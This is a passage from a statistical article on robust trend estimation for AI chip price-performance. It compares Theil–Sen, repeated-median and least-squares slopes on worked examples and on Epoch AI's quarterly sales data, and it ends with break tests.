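**The repeated median** uses the same slopes but takes medians twice. Siegel (1980), in *Robust Regression Using Repeated Medians*, proposed finding, for each point, the median slope of the lines from it to all the others, and then the median of those n medians. The slopes fit in a square table, in which each pair appears twice:

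| Chip from year | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Median of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 2.5 | 4.5 | – | 2.17 |

Six of the ten pairwise slopes are 0.5, so Theil–Sen gives 0.5. The repeated median gives the same slope because four of the five row medians are 0.5.

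Both methods estimate only the slope, b, so the intercept must be calculated separately. The simplest choice is the median of yᵢ − b × tᵢ, which Raymaekers (2023) uses for both estimators in *robslopes*. For the five chips, these remainders are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the intercept is 0. Siegel also proposed a repeated median of the intercepts of all the pairwise lines. That takes more computation for little gain, since Hossjer, Rousseeuw and Ruts (1995) found that in large samples a bad point has the same influence on either version.

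Some software calculates the intercept differently. PNNL's *Nonparametric Estimate of Trend*, from a US national laboratory, uses the median value minus b times the median date. On a short series, one bad price can shift this intercept even when it leaves the median remainder unchanged. Suppose the fifth chip has its correct value of 2, but a bad price puts the middle chip at 5 instead of 1. Theil–Sen still gives a slope of 0.5, and the median remainder is still 0. But the median value is now 1.5, so PNNL's rule gives an intercept of 0.5, which makes the whole line too high by a year's progress.

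### Least squares as an average of slopes

The least-squares formula looks nothing like the other two, but it uses the same pairwise slopes. Cifarelli (1978), in *Estimation of the regression slope by means of Gini's cograduation index*, writes it as

b = Σ (tⱼ − tᵢ)² × sᵢⱼ / Σ (tⱼ − tᵢ)²

where both sums run over all pairs. In other words, the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the pairwise slopes, and the weight of each pair is the square of the time between the two chips.

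The weights make sense if the data are clean. An error in one chip's value changes the slope to a chip four years away by a quarter as much as the slope to a chip one year away. Slopes between chips further apart in time are therefore more precise, and squaring the gap gives them the right amount of extra weight. But a bad price at the end of the series affects the slopes with the longest gaps. In the five-chip example, the squared gaps add up to 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30 for the four bad slopes and 20 for the six good ones, so the slopes involving the one bad chip get 60% of the weight.

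Theil–Sen drops the weights from this average, so slopes involving the bad chip count for 40% of the total instead of 60%. It also replaces the average with a median, so it no longer matters how far off the bad slopes are. The median accounts for most of the improvement, since an unweighted average of the ten slopes is 1.33, slightly worse than least squares.

*Asymptotics of the Repeated Median Slope Estimator* (Hossjer, Rousseeuw and Croux, 1994) traces the averaging of pairwise slopes to Boscovich, who in 1757 averaged all ten slopes from five observations and then tried averaging only eight. For the five chips here, dropping the highest and lowest slopes lowers the average to 1.04, still twice the true rate.

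### How many bad prices each estimator survives

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For least squares, one bad point is enough. If the last of the five chips is d doublings too high, the slope rises by 0.2 × d, which has no limit as d grows. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) gives the breakdown point of both least squares and least absolute deviations as 1/n for n data points, which approaches 0% as the series grows.

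A single outlier can mislead least squares even in a larger sample. In *TSLiNGAM*, Leyder, Raymaekers and Verdonck (2023) tested methods that use fitted slopes to infer which of two variables causes the other. They simulated 500 observations and replaced one with an outlier. For some positions of the outlier, a method using least squares got the causal direction wrong. Versions using Theil–Sen or the repeated median got it right in every run.

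**Theil–Sen: 29.3%.** This figure comes from counting pairs. Suppose a share e of the chips have bad prices. A pair gives a good slope only if both of its chips are good, and in a long series the share of such pairs is (1 − e)². The median stays among the good slopes as long as they make up at least half of the total:

(1 − e)² ≥ 1/2, so e ≤ 1 − √(1/2) = 0.293

In a short series, one has to count the pairs exactly to find how many bad prices Theil–Sen can withstand. With 10 chips there are 45 pairs. Two bad prices leave 28 good pairs, which is more than half, but three leave only 21. Theil–Sen can withstand five bad prices with 20 chips, and 19 with the 68 chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues could price.

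This worst case, in which all the bad slopes are wrong in the same direction, happens when the bad chips are at one end of the series. A chip in the middle with too low a price makes the slopes from earlier chips too steep and the slopes to later chips too shallow, and these errors largely cancel.

Bad chips can still shift an estimate that survives them. If two of ten chips are bad and both are at the end, all 17 slopes that involve them may lie above the 28 good ones. The median of the 45 slopes, the 23rd from the bottom, is then the 23rd of the good slopes instead of the middle one. This doesn't show in the five-chip example because its good slopes are all identical. With real scatter, the estimate would be noticeably too high.

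**The repeated median has a breakdown point of 50%.** It avoids the squaring by taking medians in two stages. The lines from a good chip to other good chips have good slopes, so that chip's inner median is safe if most of the other chips are good. The outer median is safe if most of the inner medians are, which again requires only that most chips are good. With 20 chips, the repeated median tolerates nine bad prices.

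Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, noted that none of the earlier estimators he listed, including Theil's, could tolerate 30% bad data when fitting a straight line, and that no method could tolerate more than 50%. When more than half the data are bad, it is impossible to tell from the data alone which points to trust.

How well **least absolute deviations** resists bad points depends on the dates. The method ignored the bad price completely in the five-chip example, but its published breakdown point is 1/n because the definition allows a bad point to have any date as well as any value, and the method is weak against points that are isolated in time.

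If we pivot the line around the chip from year 1, tilting it up towards the bad chip, each unit of extra slope adds 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to the total distance from the other good chips. It takes only 3 off the distance from a bad chip in year 4, so the overall total increases. If the last chip came out in year 9 instead, with the same sixteenfold error, it would stand at 8.5 instead of the correct 4.5. Each unit of extra slope would then remove 8 and add only 4, so the line with the smallest total distance runs through the bad chip. Its slope is 1.0, double the true rate. Least squares gives 0.98, so least absolute deviations does slightly worse here than the method it was meant to improve on. Theil–Sen and the repeated median still give 0.5.

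Siegel has a figure of the same failure, in which a single point controls the line. Several bad chips together at one end can also control it. If the dates are correct and evenly spaced, the same pivoting argument shows that least absolute deviations fails once about a quarter of the chips are bad and all at the same end. Price-performance series often have a lone early chip or a gap before the newest generation, so the method isn't a safe choice for them.

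### What the protection costs on clean data

Efficiency measures how precise an estimator is when there are no bad points. Here it is the variance of the least-squares slope divided by the variance of the other estimator's slope, for normally distributed errors. An estimator with 50% efficiency needs twice as many chips to match the precision of least squares.

Theil–Sen costs very little. For evenly spaced dates, Cifarelli gives the variances of both slopes in large samples, taking the one for Theil–Sen from a theorem of Sen's. Their ratio is

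12 × σ² × (∫ f²)²

where f is the probability density of the errors and σ² their variance. For normal errors the integral is 1 / (2σ√π), and the efficiency comes to 3/π, or 95%. It depends on the spacing. When the dates themselves follow a normal distribution, crowded in the middle and sparse at the ends, Hossjer and colleagues give about 91%.

Tasdan (2026), in *Smoothed Rank-Based Regression Estimation Using Wilcoxon Score Functions*, mistakenly gives the figure for normal errors as 86.4%, which is the lowest value the ratio can take across all error distributions.

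If the errors have heavier tails than the normal, Theil–Sen is often the more precise of the two. Suppose 90% of prices have ordinary errors and 10% have errors ten times as wide, which is a fair caricature of a chip database. The formula then gives Theil–Sen about 7 times the efficiency of least squares. Tasdan simulated this case with 50 points and found a ratio of 6.6. (The simulated least-squares errors for normal data are about eight times what the stated set-up implies, so the formula is the better evidence.)

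The repeated median loses more efficiency. Siegel simulated 10,000 series for each case and found an efficiency of 69% with 10 evenly spaced points and 73% with 20. At 73%, a repeated-median fit to 20 chips is about as precise as a least-squares fit to 15.

The efficiency usually quoted for the repeated median, 40.5%, is too pessimistic for chip data. It comes from Hossjer and colleagues and applies to infinitely large samples with normally distributed dates. In their simulations with such dates, the efficiency was between 53% and 62% for every sample size from 20 to 40,000, which they explain by its extremely slow approach to the limit.

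| Estimator | Breakdown point | Bad prices survived out of 20, even spacing | Efficiency on normal errors, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Least absolute deviations | 0% if dates can be anything | 4 | 64% |
| Theil–Sen | 29.3% | 5 | 95% |
| Repeated median | 50% | 9 | 73% with 20 points |

Least absolute deviations comes out behind Theil–Sen in every column. The real choice is between the other three.

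### Sen's interval

Sen (1968), in *Estimates of the Regression Coefficient Based on Kendall's Tau*, also derived a confidence interval from the pairwise slopes. The interval requires the errors to be independent and drawn from the same continuous distribution, but they don't have to be normal.

If b is the true slope, subtracting b × t from every chip's value leaves only scatter, which has no tendency to rise or fall over time. The later chip should therefore have the larger remainder in about half of all pairs. This happens exactly when the pair's slope is greater than b, so the numbers of pairwise slopes above and below b should differ only by chance. The distribution of Kendall's rank correlation shows how large a difference chance can produce. The interval consists of every value of b for which the difference is not surprisingly large.

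In practice, the analyst sorts the N pairwise slopes and drops the same number k from each end. For a 95% interval,

k ≈ (N − 1.96 × √(n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18)) / 2, rounded down

With 20 chips, N is 190 and the square root is 30.8, so k is 64. The interval runs from the 65th slope to the 126th, roughly the middle third of the slopes. Taking the middle 95% instead is an easy mistake and would give a far wider interval.

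With very few chips, it is better to calculate the interval exactly by counting the possible orders of the errors. Five independent errors can fall in 120 orders, all equally likely. The true slope lies outside the full range of the pairwise slopes in only two of these orders, the one where the errors rise at every step and the one where they fall at every step. The full range is therefore a 98% interval, and in the five-chip example it runs from 0.5 to 4.5. Dropping one slope from each end gives a 92% interval of 0.5 to 2.5. The bad price had no effect on the estimate, but it stretched the interval to include growth of more than 400% a year, which is reasonable with only five data points, one of them far out of line with the rest.

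With four chips, even an interval spanning the full range of pairwise slopes has a confidence level of only 92%. Cifarelli's four-point example has the same limit, though it uses a different measure of rank correlation.

The interval's main weakness is that it assumes the points are independent. Chips from one generation tend to lie on the same side of the trend, which makes the interval too narrow. R Documentation's *mannKen*, the manual page for a routine that computes this slope, warns that the routine ignores correlation between successive points and advises leaving enough time between them. Consecutive quarters of a sales-weighted series badly violate the independence assumption because they mostly describe the same chips.

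### Release dates, duplicates and sales weights

Two chips released on the same day have no slope between them. Sen's estimator leaves such pairs out, and Raymaekers does the same in the inner step of the repeated median. Least squares needs no special rule, because a gap of zero gives the pair a weight of zero. For Sen's interval, N should count only the remaining pairs, and each group of m chips that share a date lowers the quantity under the square root by m(m − 1)(2m + 5)/18.

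Chips with nearly the same release date cause more trouble than exact ties. If two chips came out a month apart and one offers twice the performance per dollar of the other, the slope between them is plus or minus 12 doublings a year. Least squares gives that pair almost no weight, but Theil–Sen counts it as much as a pair released nine years apart.

Such slopes are nearly pure noise. They fall on both sides of the true value, so they don't bias the estimate much, but they do make it less precise. According to large-sample theory, Theil–Sen's efficiency drops from 95% to about 72% if the chips fall into two tight clusters of equal size, and to about 92% if they fall into five evenly spaced clusters. Leaving out the pairs within each cluster restores 95% in both cases, and a simple way to do this is to give all chips of one generation the same date. This correction matters most for a series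 that covers only two or three generations, such as one that starts in 2023.

Another remedy is a weighted median, which weights each slope by the time between its two chips. This brings back some of the weakness of least squares. In the five-chip example, the gaps for the six good slopes add up to 10, and so do the gaps for the four bad ones. The bad slopes therefore have exactly half the weight, and any value from 0.5 to 1.5 is a weighted median. With one more year between the fourth and fifth chips, the bad slopes would have more than half the weight.

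Listing several versions of one chip gives that chip too much weight. If a series contains the ten V100 rows from Epoch AI's list and 14 other chips, the V100 is involved in 61% of the usable slopes. If it were also the oldest or newest chip in the series, an error in the price used for all ten rows could change the Theil–Sen slope by any amount. The error would have a limited effect on the repeated median, because ten rows out of 24 are fewer than half. The intervals for both estimators would be too narrow, since ten copies of a chip contain no more information than one. Keeping one row per design avoids these problems.

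**Weighting by sales.** An analyst may want a chip that sold in the millions to count for more than one that hardly sold. In least squares, each pair of chips is then weighted by the product of their two sales weights and the squared time gap between them. Theil–Sen can use a weighted median, with each pair's slope weighted by the product of the two sales weights.

When the chips are weighted, the breakdown point is a share of the total weight rather than of the number of chips. A single chip with more than a third of the total weight can break a weighted Theil–Sen if the other chips all have small weights. This could easily happen in AI hardware, where a few NVIDIA products account for most of the spending.

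Weighting within each quarter, as Epoch AI does, and then fitting a line to the quarterly averages doesn't solve the problem. Three years of data give 12 points. Theil–Sen can withstand three bad points, and the repeated median can withstand five. If a chip with the wrong price dominates sales for six quarters, half the points are bad, and no choice of estimator will fix that. The only protection is to check the prices of the best-selling chips.

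**Computing time.** The direct method calculates the slope between every pair of points, which means 2,278 slopes for 68 chips and about 110,000 for the 470 GPUs in Epoch AI's 2022 data. Any laptop can do this almost instantly, even when a moving window requires many refits. But the second set of street prices that AI Impacts collected yields about 51 billion pairs, too many for most computers to store. Raymaekers's package has quicker algorithms, whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of points. It fitted both estimators to a dataset of 327,346 airline flights.

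### When least squares is the better choice

The five-chip example makes least squares look worse than it usually is. A more typical case has 20 chips spread evenly over ten years, a true slope of 0.5 doublings a year, and normal scatter with a standard deviation of one doubling. The least-squares slope has a standard error of 0.074 in this case. The table shows approximately how much the estimated slope rises on average, in doublings per year, when the analyst overstates the last chip's price-performance.

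| Last chip overstated by | Least squares | Theil–Sen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 4 times | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| 16 times | 0.109 | 0.048 |
| More than that | No limit | 0.048 |

A price that is wrong by a factor of two moves both estimates by only about a third of the standard error, raising the growth rate from 41% to about 44% a year. Theil–Sen helps only when the error is larger. With a sixteenfold error, least squares gives about 52% a year and Theil–Sen about 46%.

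Errors of that size are also the easiest to spot on a plot. If an analyst has traced every price to a source and checked the chips far from the line, the remaining errors are mostly ones such as undisclosed discounts, which rarely exceed a factor of two. Least squares is then slightly more precise than Theil–Sen and clearly more precise than the repeated median.

Least squares can also include variables other than the date. For example, an analyst can add a term for the switch to tensor cores and estimate the size of that jump together with the growth rate. Tasdan notes that Theil–Sen doesn't extend easily to several variables. The repeated median does, but according to Hossjer and colleagues, its estimates then no longer transform consistently when the analyst rescales or recombines the variables.

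A more basic reason to prefer least squares is that some outliers are correct, such as the TPU v6e's large lead over the H100. Median-based estimators limit the effect of such a chip just as they limit the effect of a wrong price. They also limit the effect of accurate prices that depart from the old line after a slope change. This may suit a forecast of what a typical chip will offer, but an estimator used to forecast the average computing a dollar buys shouldn't discount unusually good chips.

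Running both least squares and Theil–Sen takes almost no effort. If their slopes agree to within a fraction of the standard error, the choice between them doesn't matter, and least squares is easier to explain. If they differ by more, a few chips are usually responsible. The analyst can find those chips by refitting with one chip left out at a time, and should recheck their prices before deciding which slope to believe.

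## What the estimators report when the slope changes

After the slope changes, every new chip ends up far from the old line, even if its price is correct. Median-based estimators limit the influence of points far from the line, which protects them against wrong prices but also delays their response to a real change. Under some simplifying assumptions, the length of this delay can be calculated with basic algebra.

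### One bend and no scatter

*A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) uses a simple model of a slope change at an unknown date T. In the notation used here, it is

y = a + b₁ × t up to date T

y = a + b₁ × t + (b₂ − b₁) × (t − T) after it

The slope changes from b₁ to b₂ at T, where the two lines meet, so the level doesn't jump. The paper treats the straight segments as an approximation and includes any remaining curvature in the error term.

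Suppose that log price-performance follows this model with no scatter and that there are many evenly spaced points. Designers of filters for noisy signals often start with a scatter-free case too. Fried, Einbeck and Gather's *Weighted Repeated Median Smoothing and Filtering* uses one to count how many consecutive bad readings a method can remove completely.

Let s be the share of the record that lies before the bend. Each estimator then gives a slope somewhere between the old one and the new one,

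b = b₁ + w × (b₂ − b₁)

where w is the weight on the new slope. It is 0 if the estimator hasn't noticed the change and 1 if it has forgotten the old trend.

All three estimators start from slopes between pairs of points. A share s² of the pairs lies entirely before the bend and has slope b₁, and a share (1 − s)² lies entirely after it and has slope b₂. The remaining pairs straddle the bend, and their slopes are weighted averages of b₁ and b₂. If one point comes u years before the bend and the other v years after it, the weight on b₂ is v / (u + v).

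**Least squares** averages these slopes, with each pair weighted by the square of its time gap (an identity that *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets as a textbook exercise). Over the whole record, the average comes to

w = (1 − s)² × (1 + 2s)

When 80% of the record lies before the bend, w is 0.104. Almost all of this comes from pairs that straddle the bend, which have 59% of the total weight. They are only slightly steeper than the old trend, but least squares weights them heavily because many span most of the record. Pairs entirely after the bend contribute almost nothing because their gaps are short, which leaves them only 0.16% of the weight.

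**Theil–Sen** takes the median instead. If the new slope is steeper, the pairs from before the bend have the lowest slopes. The median is exactly b₁ if these make up more than half of all pairs, which happens when s² is above 1/2, or s above 0.707.

Once s falls below 0.707, the median lies among the straddling pairs. The share of all pairs whose weight on the new slope is at most w, including the pairs from before the bend, is s² / (1 − w). Setting this share to one half gives w = 1 − 2s², which holds down to s = 0.5. For s between 0.5 and 0.293, counting pairs from the highest weight down gives w = 2(1 − s)². Below 0.293, more than half of the pairs lie entirely after the bend, so w is 1.

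**The repeated median** switches directly from the old slope to the new one. It stays on the old slope while most points come before the bend, just as it withstands bad prices while most prices are good. The weight w is therefore 0 while s is above 1/2 and 1 once s is below 1/2.

| Share of record before the bend | Years since the bend, if ten came before it | Least squares | Theil–Sen | Repeated median |
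|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1 |

After ten years at the old slope, the Theil–Sen estimate does not start to change until about 4.1 years into the new one, or two generations of NVIDIA chips at the company's recent pace. It reaches the new slope only after 24 years at that slope. The repeated median stays at the old slope for ten years after the change, then switches to the new one all at once. The least-squares estimate approaches the new slope but never fully reaches it.

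Suppose price-performance grew 41% a year for ten years and then 100% a year. After 2.5 years of the faster growth, least squares gives 47%, while Theil–Sen and the repeated median still give 41%. After 6.7 years, least squares gives 60%, Theil–Sen gives 56%, and the repeated median still gives 41%. Least squares responds first, but slowly. The same weights apply to a slowdown.

The delay is 0.41 times the length of the old stretch for Theil–Sen and the full length for the repeated median. An analyst who adds older chips to make the estimate more precise therefore also makes it slower to respond to a recent change. With five years of old data instead of ten, the Theil–Sen estimate would start to move after about two years.

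The fitted level also lags, so a forecast that extends the fitted line starts from an outdated level. In the same example, 2.5 years after the bend, the newest chips are 1.25 doublings above the old line. The least-squares line ends only 0.45 doublings above the old line, which puts current price-performance at 57% of its true value. Theil–Sen and the repeated median, with the median remainder as the intercept, still follow the old line and put current price-performance at 42% of its true value.

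### What scatter changes

Theil–Sen responds sooner than the formulas suggest because real chips scatter around the trend. Without scatter, the slopes from before the bend are identical, so the median can stay at their value until they no longer make up most of the slopes. Scatter spreads those slopes out, so every pair of chips that straddles the bend and becomes a little steeper pushes the median up a little.

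When the scatter is large compared with the bend and the dates are evenly spaced, the bend shifts the Theil–Sen slope by the same amount, on average, as the least-squares slope. This is because a pair's chance of having a slope above b₁ rises in proportion to the extra difference the bend creates between its two values. The sum of those differences over all pairs equals the numerator of the least-squares formula, up to a constant factor.

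Individual chips are close to this case. If they scatter by a factor of two, the newest chips are 1.25 doublings from the old line, which is about the size of ordinary scatter. The Theil–Sen estimate would change nearly as much as the least-squares estimate, and neither would change much. A run of moderately wrong prices looks the same as a change in trend, so Theil–Sen offers little protection against it.

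The repeated median also starts to move after fewer points have changed when the data are noisy. In *Modified repeated median filters*, Bernholt, Fried and colleagues simulated windows of 21 noisy observations and raised a growing number of them at the end to mimic a level jump entering the window. Without noise, raising up to nine of the 21 points doesn't move the repeated median. In the simulations, modified versions with a shorter inner window did well with up to about six raised points, and the plain repeated median did slightly worse. Most of the error was bias rather than random variation, so averaging many estimates wouldn't have removed it.

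A sales-weighted series, by contrast, has little scatter because consecutive quarters include mostly the same chips, so the scatter-free formulas describe it fairly well.

### Level jumps

In ten quarters of invented data, price-performance is flat for the first seven, doubles, and stays flat for the last three. Least squares gives growth of about 42% a year. Theil–Sen and the repeated median both give zero.

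Of the 45 pairs of quarters, 21 lie within the first plateau and 3 within the second. These 24 pairs all have a slope of zero and make up just over half the total, so the median of the pairwise slopes is zero. In the repeated median, each of the first seven quarters has a zero slope to six of the other nine, so seven of the ten inner medians are zero, and the overall median is zero too. Both methods therefore discard the step between the plateaus, which is the only progress in the record, as they would contaminated data.

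Least squares doesn't discard the jump, but it turns it into steady growth that never happened. For a long, evenly spaced record of T years with a jump of J doublings after a share s of it, the jump adds

6 × s × (1 − s) × J / T

doublings a year to the slope. A jump in the middle adds 1.5 × J / T, which is half as much again as the average growth it actually caused. Near either end it adds very little.

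The median-based results are also less stable than they look. The table shows what happens if the second plateau goes on for longer.

| Flat quarters after the doubling | Least squares | Theil–Sen | Repeated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 42% | 32% | 0% |
| 7 | 35% | 29% | 32% |
| 14 | 19% | 0% | 0% |

Adding one quarter with no change in price-performance raises the Theil–Sen estimate from zero to 32% a year. Pairs of quarters with zero slope are no longer a majority, by a single pair, so the median is now the smallest positive slope. Once the second plateau is long enough, zero-slope pairs are a majority again and the estimate returns to zero. Scatter would make these changes more gradual, but a smooth sales-weighted series has little scatter.

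A related mistake is to report a significance test next to the slope without noticing that the two disagree. Kendall's rank correlation, on which Sen based the interval for the slope, compares the numbers of rising and falling pairs. In the original ten quarters, 21 pairs rise and none fall. Only one of the 120 ways to place three high values among ten quarters puts all three at the end. The upward trend is therefore significant by this test if the quarters are independent, even though Sen's estimate of its slope is zero.

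These problems are worst when the record contains a single generation change. With three plateaus of equal length, only a third of the pairs of points fall on the same plateau, and neither median-based method estimates a slope of zero. A decade of datacenter chips includes about five generations, enough for the steps to roughly approximate a slope, but a series that starts in 2023 includes too few.

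If the analyst knows when the jump happened, it is better to measure the jump directly than to estimate a slope. Hirsch, Alexander and Smith's guide to river pollution trends, included in the US Geological Survey's *Branch of Systems Analysis Technical Memorandum 91.1* (1991), describes an estimator that takes the median of all differences between the values after the jump and those before it. In the ten-quarter example, each of the 21 differences is exactly one doubling, so the estimate is one doubling, which is correct.

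USGS restricts such comparisons to records with a known event, such as the completion of a dam or a treatment plant, or a gap longer than about a third of the record. Its guide warns strongly against choosing the date by looking for the biggest step in the data, because the usual significance level is then wrong. A chip's launch date comes from outside the data, but buyers take several quarters to switch to a new generation, so a launch produces a ramp in the sales-weighted series rather than a clean step.

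### Twelve quarters of AI chip sales

Epoch AI publishes quarterly spending on each chip from 2023 to 2025, along with the chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. Averaging relative performance per dollar across chips, weighted by spending, gives the series behind the 49% headline figure. In the first quarter of 2023, for example, buyers spent $0.76 billion on A100s (relative performance per dollar of 0.63), $1.83 billion on H100s and H200s (0.80), and $1.19 billion on other chips (1.28). The weighted average is 3.47 / 3.78 = 0.92.

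| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 2025 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.32 |

The next table gives the annual growth rate from several methods. In the last column, the final value is ten times too large, as if someone had misplaced a decimal point.

| Method | Correct data | Last value ten times too large |
|---|---|---|
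| Least squares | 49% | 112% |
| Theil–Sen | 49–50% | 56% |
| Repeated median | 26% | 26% |
| Median quarterly change, annualised | 24% | 26% |
| Least squares, first six quarters | 7% | 7% |
| Least squares, last six quarters | 97% | 636% |
| Theil–Sen, first six quarters | 12% | 12% |
| Theil–Sen, last six quarters | 113% | 140% |

These calculations use the published inputs, which are rounded. The rounding hardly changes the least squares and Theil–Sen estimates from all twelve quarters, but it could move the repeated median by a few percentage points, as explained below.

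Least squares and Theil–Sen agree almost perfectly here because the series bends near the middle. There, the scatter-free formulas give both estimators a weight of one half on the new slope, so both mix the slow and fast periods in nearly equal parts. Their agreement is useful evidence against a badly wrong price, but it doesn't suggest that the growth rate is constant or that the choice of method is unimportant.

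The formula comes close to the right number. Averaging the 7% and 97% slopes equally on the log scale gives 45% a year. The remaining few percentage points arise because the later fitted line is about 5% higher than the earlier one where the two should meet.

Buyers saw price-performance rise 2.54-fold in the 2.75 years from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year. The least-squares estimate is higher, at 49% a year, because the series started with a dip and flattened at the end, and the line also fits the quarters in between.

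The repeated median gives 26% because it can ignore every quarter affected by NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The first of these chips in the data, the GB200, appears in the last quarter of 2024, so Blackwell affects five of the twelve quarters. A repeated median can withstand at most five bad points out of twelve, and Fried and colleagues show that it can completely remove a run of that length from a straight trend.

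The inner medians show how close it is to the limit. Seven of the twelve correspond to growth of 26% a year or less, and the other five to 61% or more. The outer median is the average of the sixth and seventh, which both come from the second and third quarters of 2024. The estimate of 26% is therefore the annualised growth between those two quarters, and rounding in either of them affects it.

Adding an invented thirteenth quarter with unchanged price-performance leaves the least-squares estimate at 49% but raises the repeated median from 26% to 47%. The repeated median jumps because, with one more quarter on the Blackwell side, the earlier quarters are no longer a majority.

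A flat quarter would not be surprising. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was only 2.5% because most spending had already moved to Blackwell. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA has since started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but recorded no Rubin sales in the quarters up to July 2026. So no new NVIDIA generation raised the average in the first half of 2026, though other makers' chips could have.

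The methods disagreed more while the change was under way. With data only up to the first quarter of 2025, after price-performance had risen 55% in two quarters, least squares would have estimated growth of 29% a year, Theil–Sen 21% and the repeated median 19%. The repeated median, the most resistant to outliers, would have missed the most growth, but its estimate would have been the best of the three if the 55% rise had turned out to be a pricing error.

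The fitted levels differ as well. For the last quarter of 2025, the least-squares line gives 2.14 and the Theil–Sen line 2.15, both about 8% below the actual 2.32. The repeated-median line gives 1.59, which is 32% too low, so a forecast that extends this line starts by underestimating how much computing a budget already buys.

### Resistance against speed

No estimator using only these data can completely ignore five bad quarters and still respond to the first five quarters of a real change, because the numbers can be identical in both cases.

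The same problem arises in intensive care, where a run of odd pulse or blood pressure readings can come from a loose sensor or a real emergency. Fried and colleagues chose the window lengths for their filters to match a medical rule that five strongly deviant readings in a row point to a relevant change, while shorter runs are usually irrelevant. The number five comes from medical experience and could not have been derived from the properties of the estimators.

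The length of a run is a less reliable guide for AI chips, because an error in a chip's price affects every quarter the chip is on sale. If the price of NVIDIA's GB300 were wrong, the error would already affect three quarters, and waiting for more quarters of data wouldn't reveal it.

Other resistant methods balance this trade-off differently. Schettlinger, Fried and Gather's *Robust Filters for Intensive Care Monitoring* compares the repeated median with least median of squares, which fits the line with the smallest median squared error. When the analyst can wait for observations on both sides of a date, least median of squares follows jumps and trend changes well, while the repeated median slightly smooths them. A forecaster always works at the end of the record, where no later observations exist. There, least median of squares takes longer to follow a jump and tends to overshoot it.

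*RobustTrend* (2019) found similar failures when it compared several filters on a series with an abrupt trend change. Two of them responded late to the change, and the repeated median overshot near it. The paper proposes its own filter as a remedy, so its comparison could be biased against the others, but both faults are what one would expect from methods that keep following the old trend after the slope changes.

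If the analyst knows where to split the record, a resistant estimator can follow a fast recent trend and still withstand a bad value. Fitted to only the last six of the twelve quarters, Theil–Sen gives 113% a year, and the tenfold error raises this only to 140%. The same error raises the least-squares estimate from 97% to 636%. However, splitting leaves a much shorter record. Six quarters have only 15 pairwise slopes, and one bad quarter affects five of them.

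### When no single slope fits

Price-performance grew about 7% a year in the first half of the record and 97% in the second. No part of the record grew steadily at 49%, which is a problem for every method that uses all twelve quarters, however well it resists outliers. The least-squares line is 22% too low at the start of 2023, 25% too high in the third quarter of 2024, and 8% too low at the end. Long runs of errors on one side of the line and then the other are a sign that the line has the wrong shape. A few bad prices would usually produce more isolated errors.

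The 49% figure is a fair summary of the pace across one flat stretch and one generation change. It would be a reasonable forecast if the next few years contained the same mix of the two. It has little support as an estimate of next year's growth, which could be close to zero during a flat stretch or close to 100% during a generation change.

Estimates of the world's AI computing capacity have the same problem, but with a slowdown. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a single growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A later analysis by Epoch AI splits the period and finds that quarterly additions of capacity grew about 6-fold a year in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The first analysis measures total capacity and the second measures new capacity, but both would grow at the same rate if growth were constant. The single rate of 3.3 lies between the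 two later estimates, and using it instead of 2.5 would make a two-year forecast of new capacity 74% too high.

Two straight lines may also be the wrong description, because growth could have increased gradually as buyers moved from older chips to Blackwell. The series would then be a curve with no particular break date. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that, given enough data, standard break tests will almost certainly reject a single straight line if the true trend is a smooth curve such as a parabola. A rejection therefore shows that the growth rate changed, but not that it changed suddenly.

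The paper also points out that fitting a separate line to each part of a split record can never increase the sum of squared errors, because both lines could match the single line. For the twelve quarters, separate least-squares lines reduce that sum by 88%. Random scatter would have produced some reduction even if the underlying growth had been steady, and choosing the split after looking at the series makes the reduction larger.

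## Testing for a break and dating it

A break is credible only if splitting the series improves the fit by more than chance would, and the improvement must be larger if the analyst chose the date by looking at the data.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

A plot of the residuals, the vertical distances from the points to the single fitted line, shows what kind of break to test for. In Epoch AI's twelve quarters of chip sales, the points start above the least-squares line, drop below it and end above it. This U shape means growth sped up. A slowdown gives an upside-down U. An upward jump in level makes the residuals fall, jump up and fall again, because the fitted line is steeper than the series on either side of the jump.

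One equation covers all these cases:

y = a + b × t + c × D + d × (t − T)₊

Here y is log price-performance and T is the date of the break. D is 0 up to T and 1 afterwards, while (t − T)₊ is 0 up to T and the time since T afterwards. c is the jump in level and d is the change in slope. If c is zero, the equation is the bent line used earlier. If c and d are both free, it amounts to two separate lines.

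When the date comes from outside the data, such as a product launch, the standard method is the Chow test. Let S₀ be the sum of squared residuals around one line and S₁ the sum around two separate lines. With n points,

F = ((S₀ − S₁) / 2) / (S₁ / (n − 4))

If there is no break and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the probability of an F at least this large is exactly (S₁ / S₀)^((n − 4) / 2).

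NVIDIA's Blackwell chips enter the sales data in the last quarter of 2024. With natural logarithms, splitting the series just before that quarter lowers the residual sum of squares from 0.238 to 0.024. The F-statistic is 35, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

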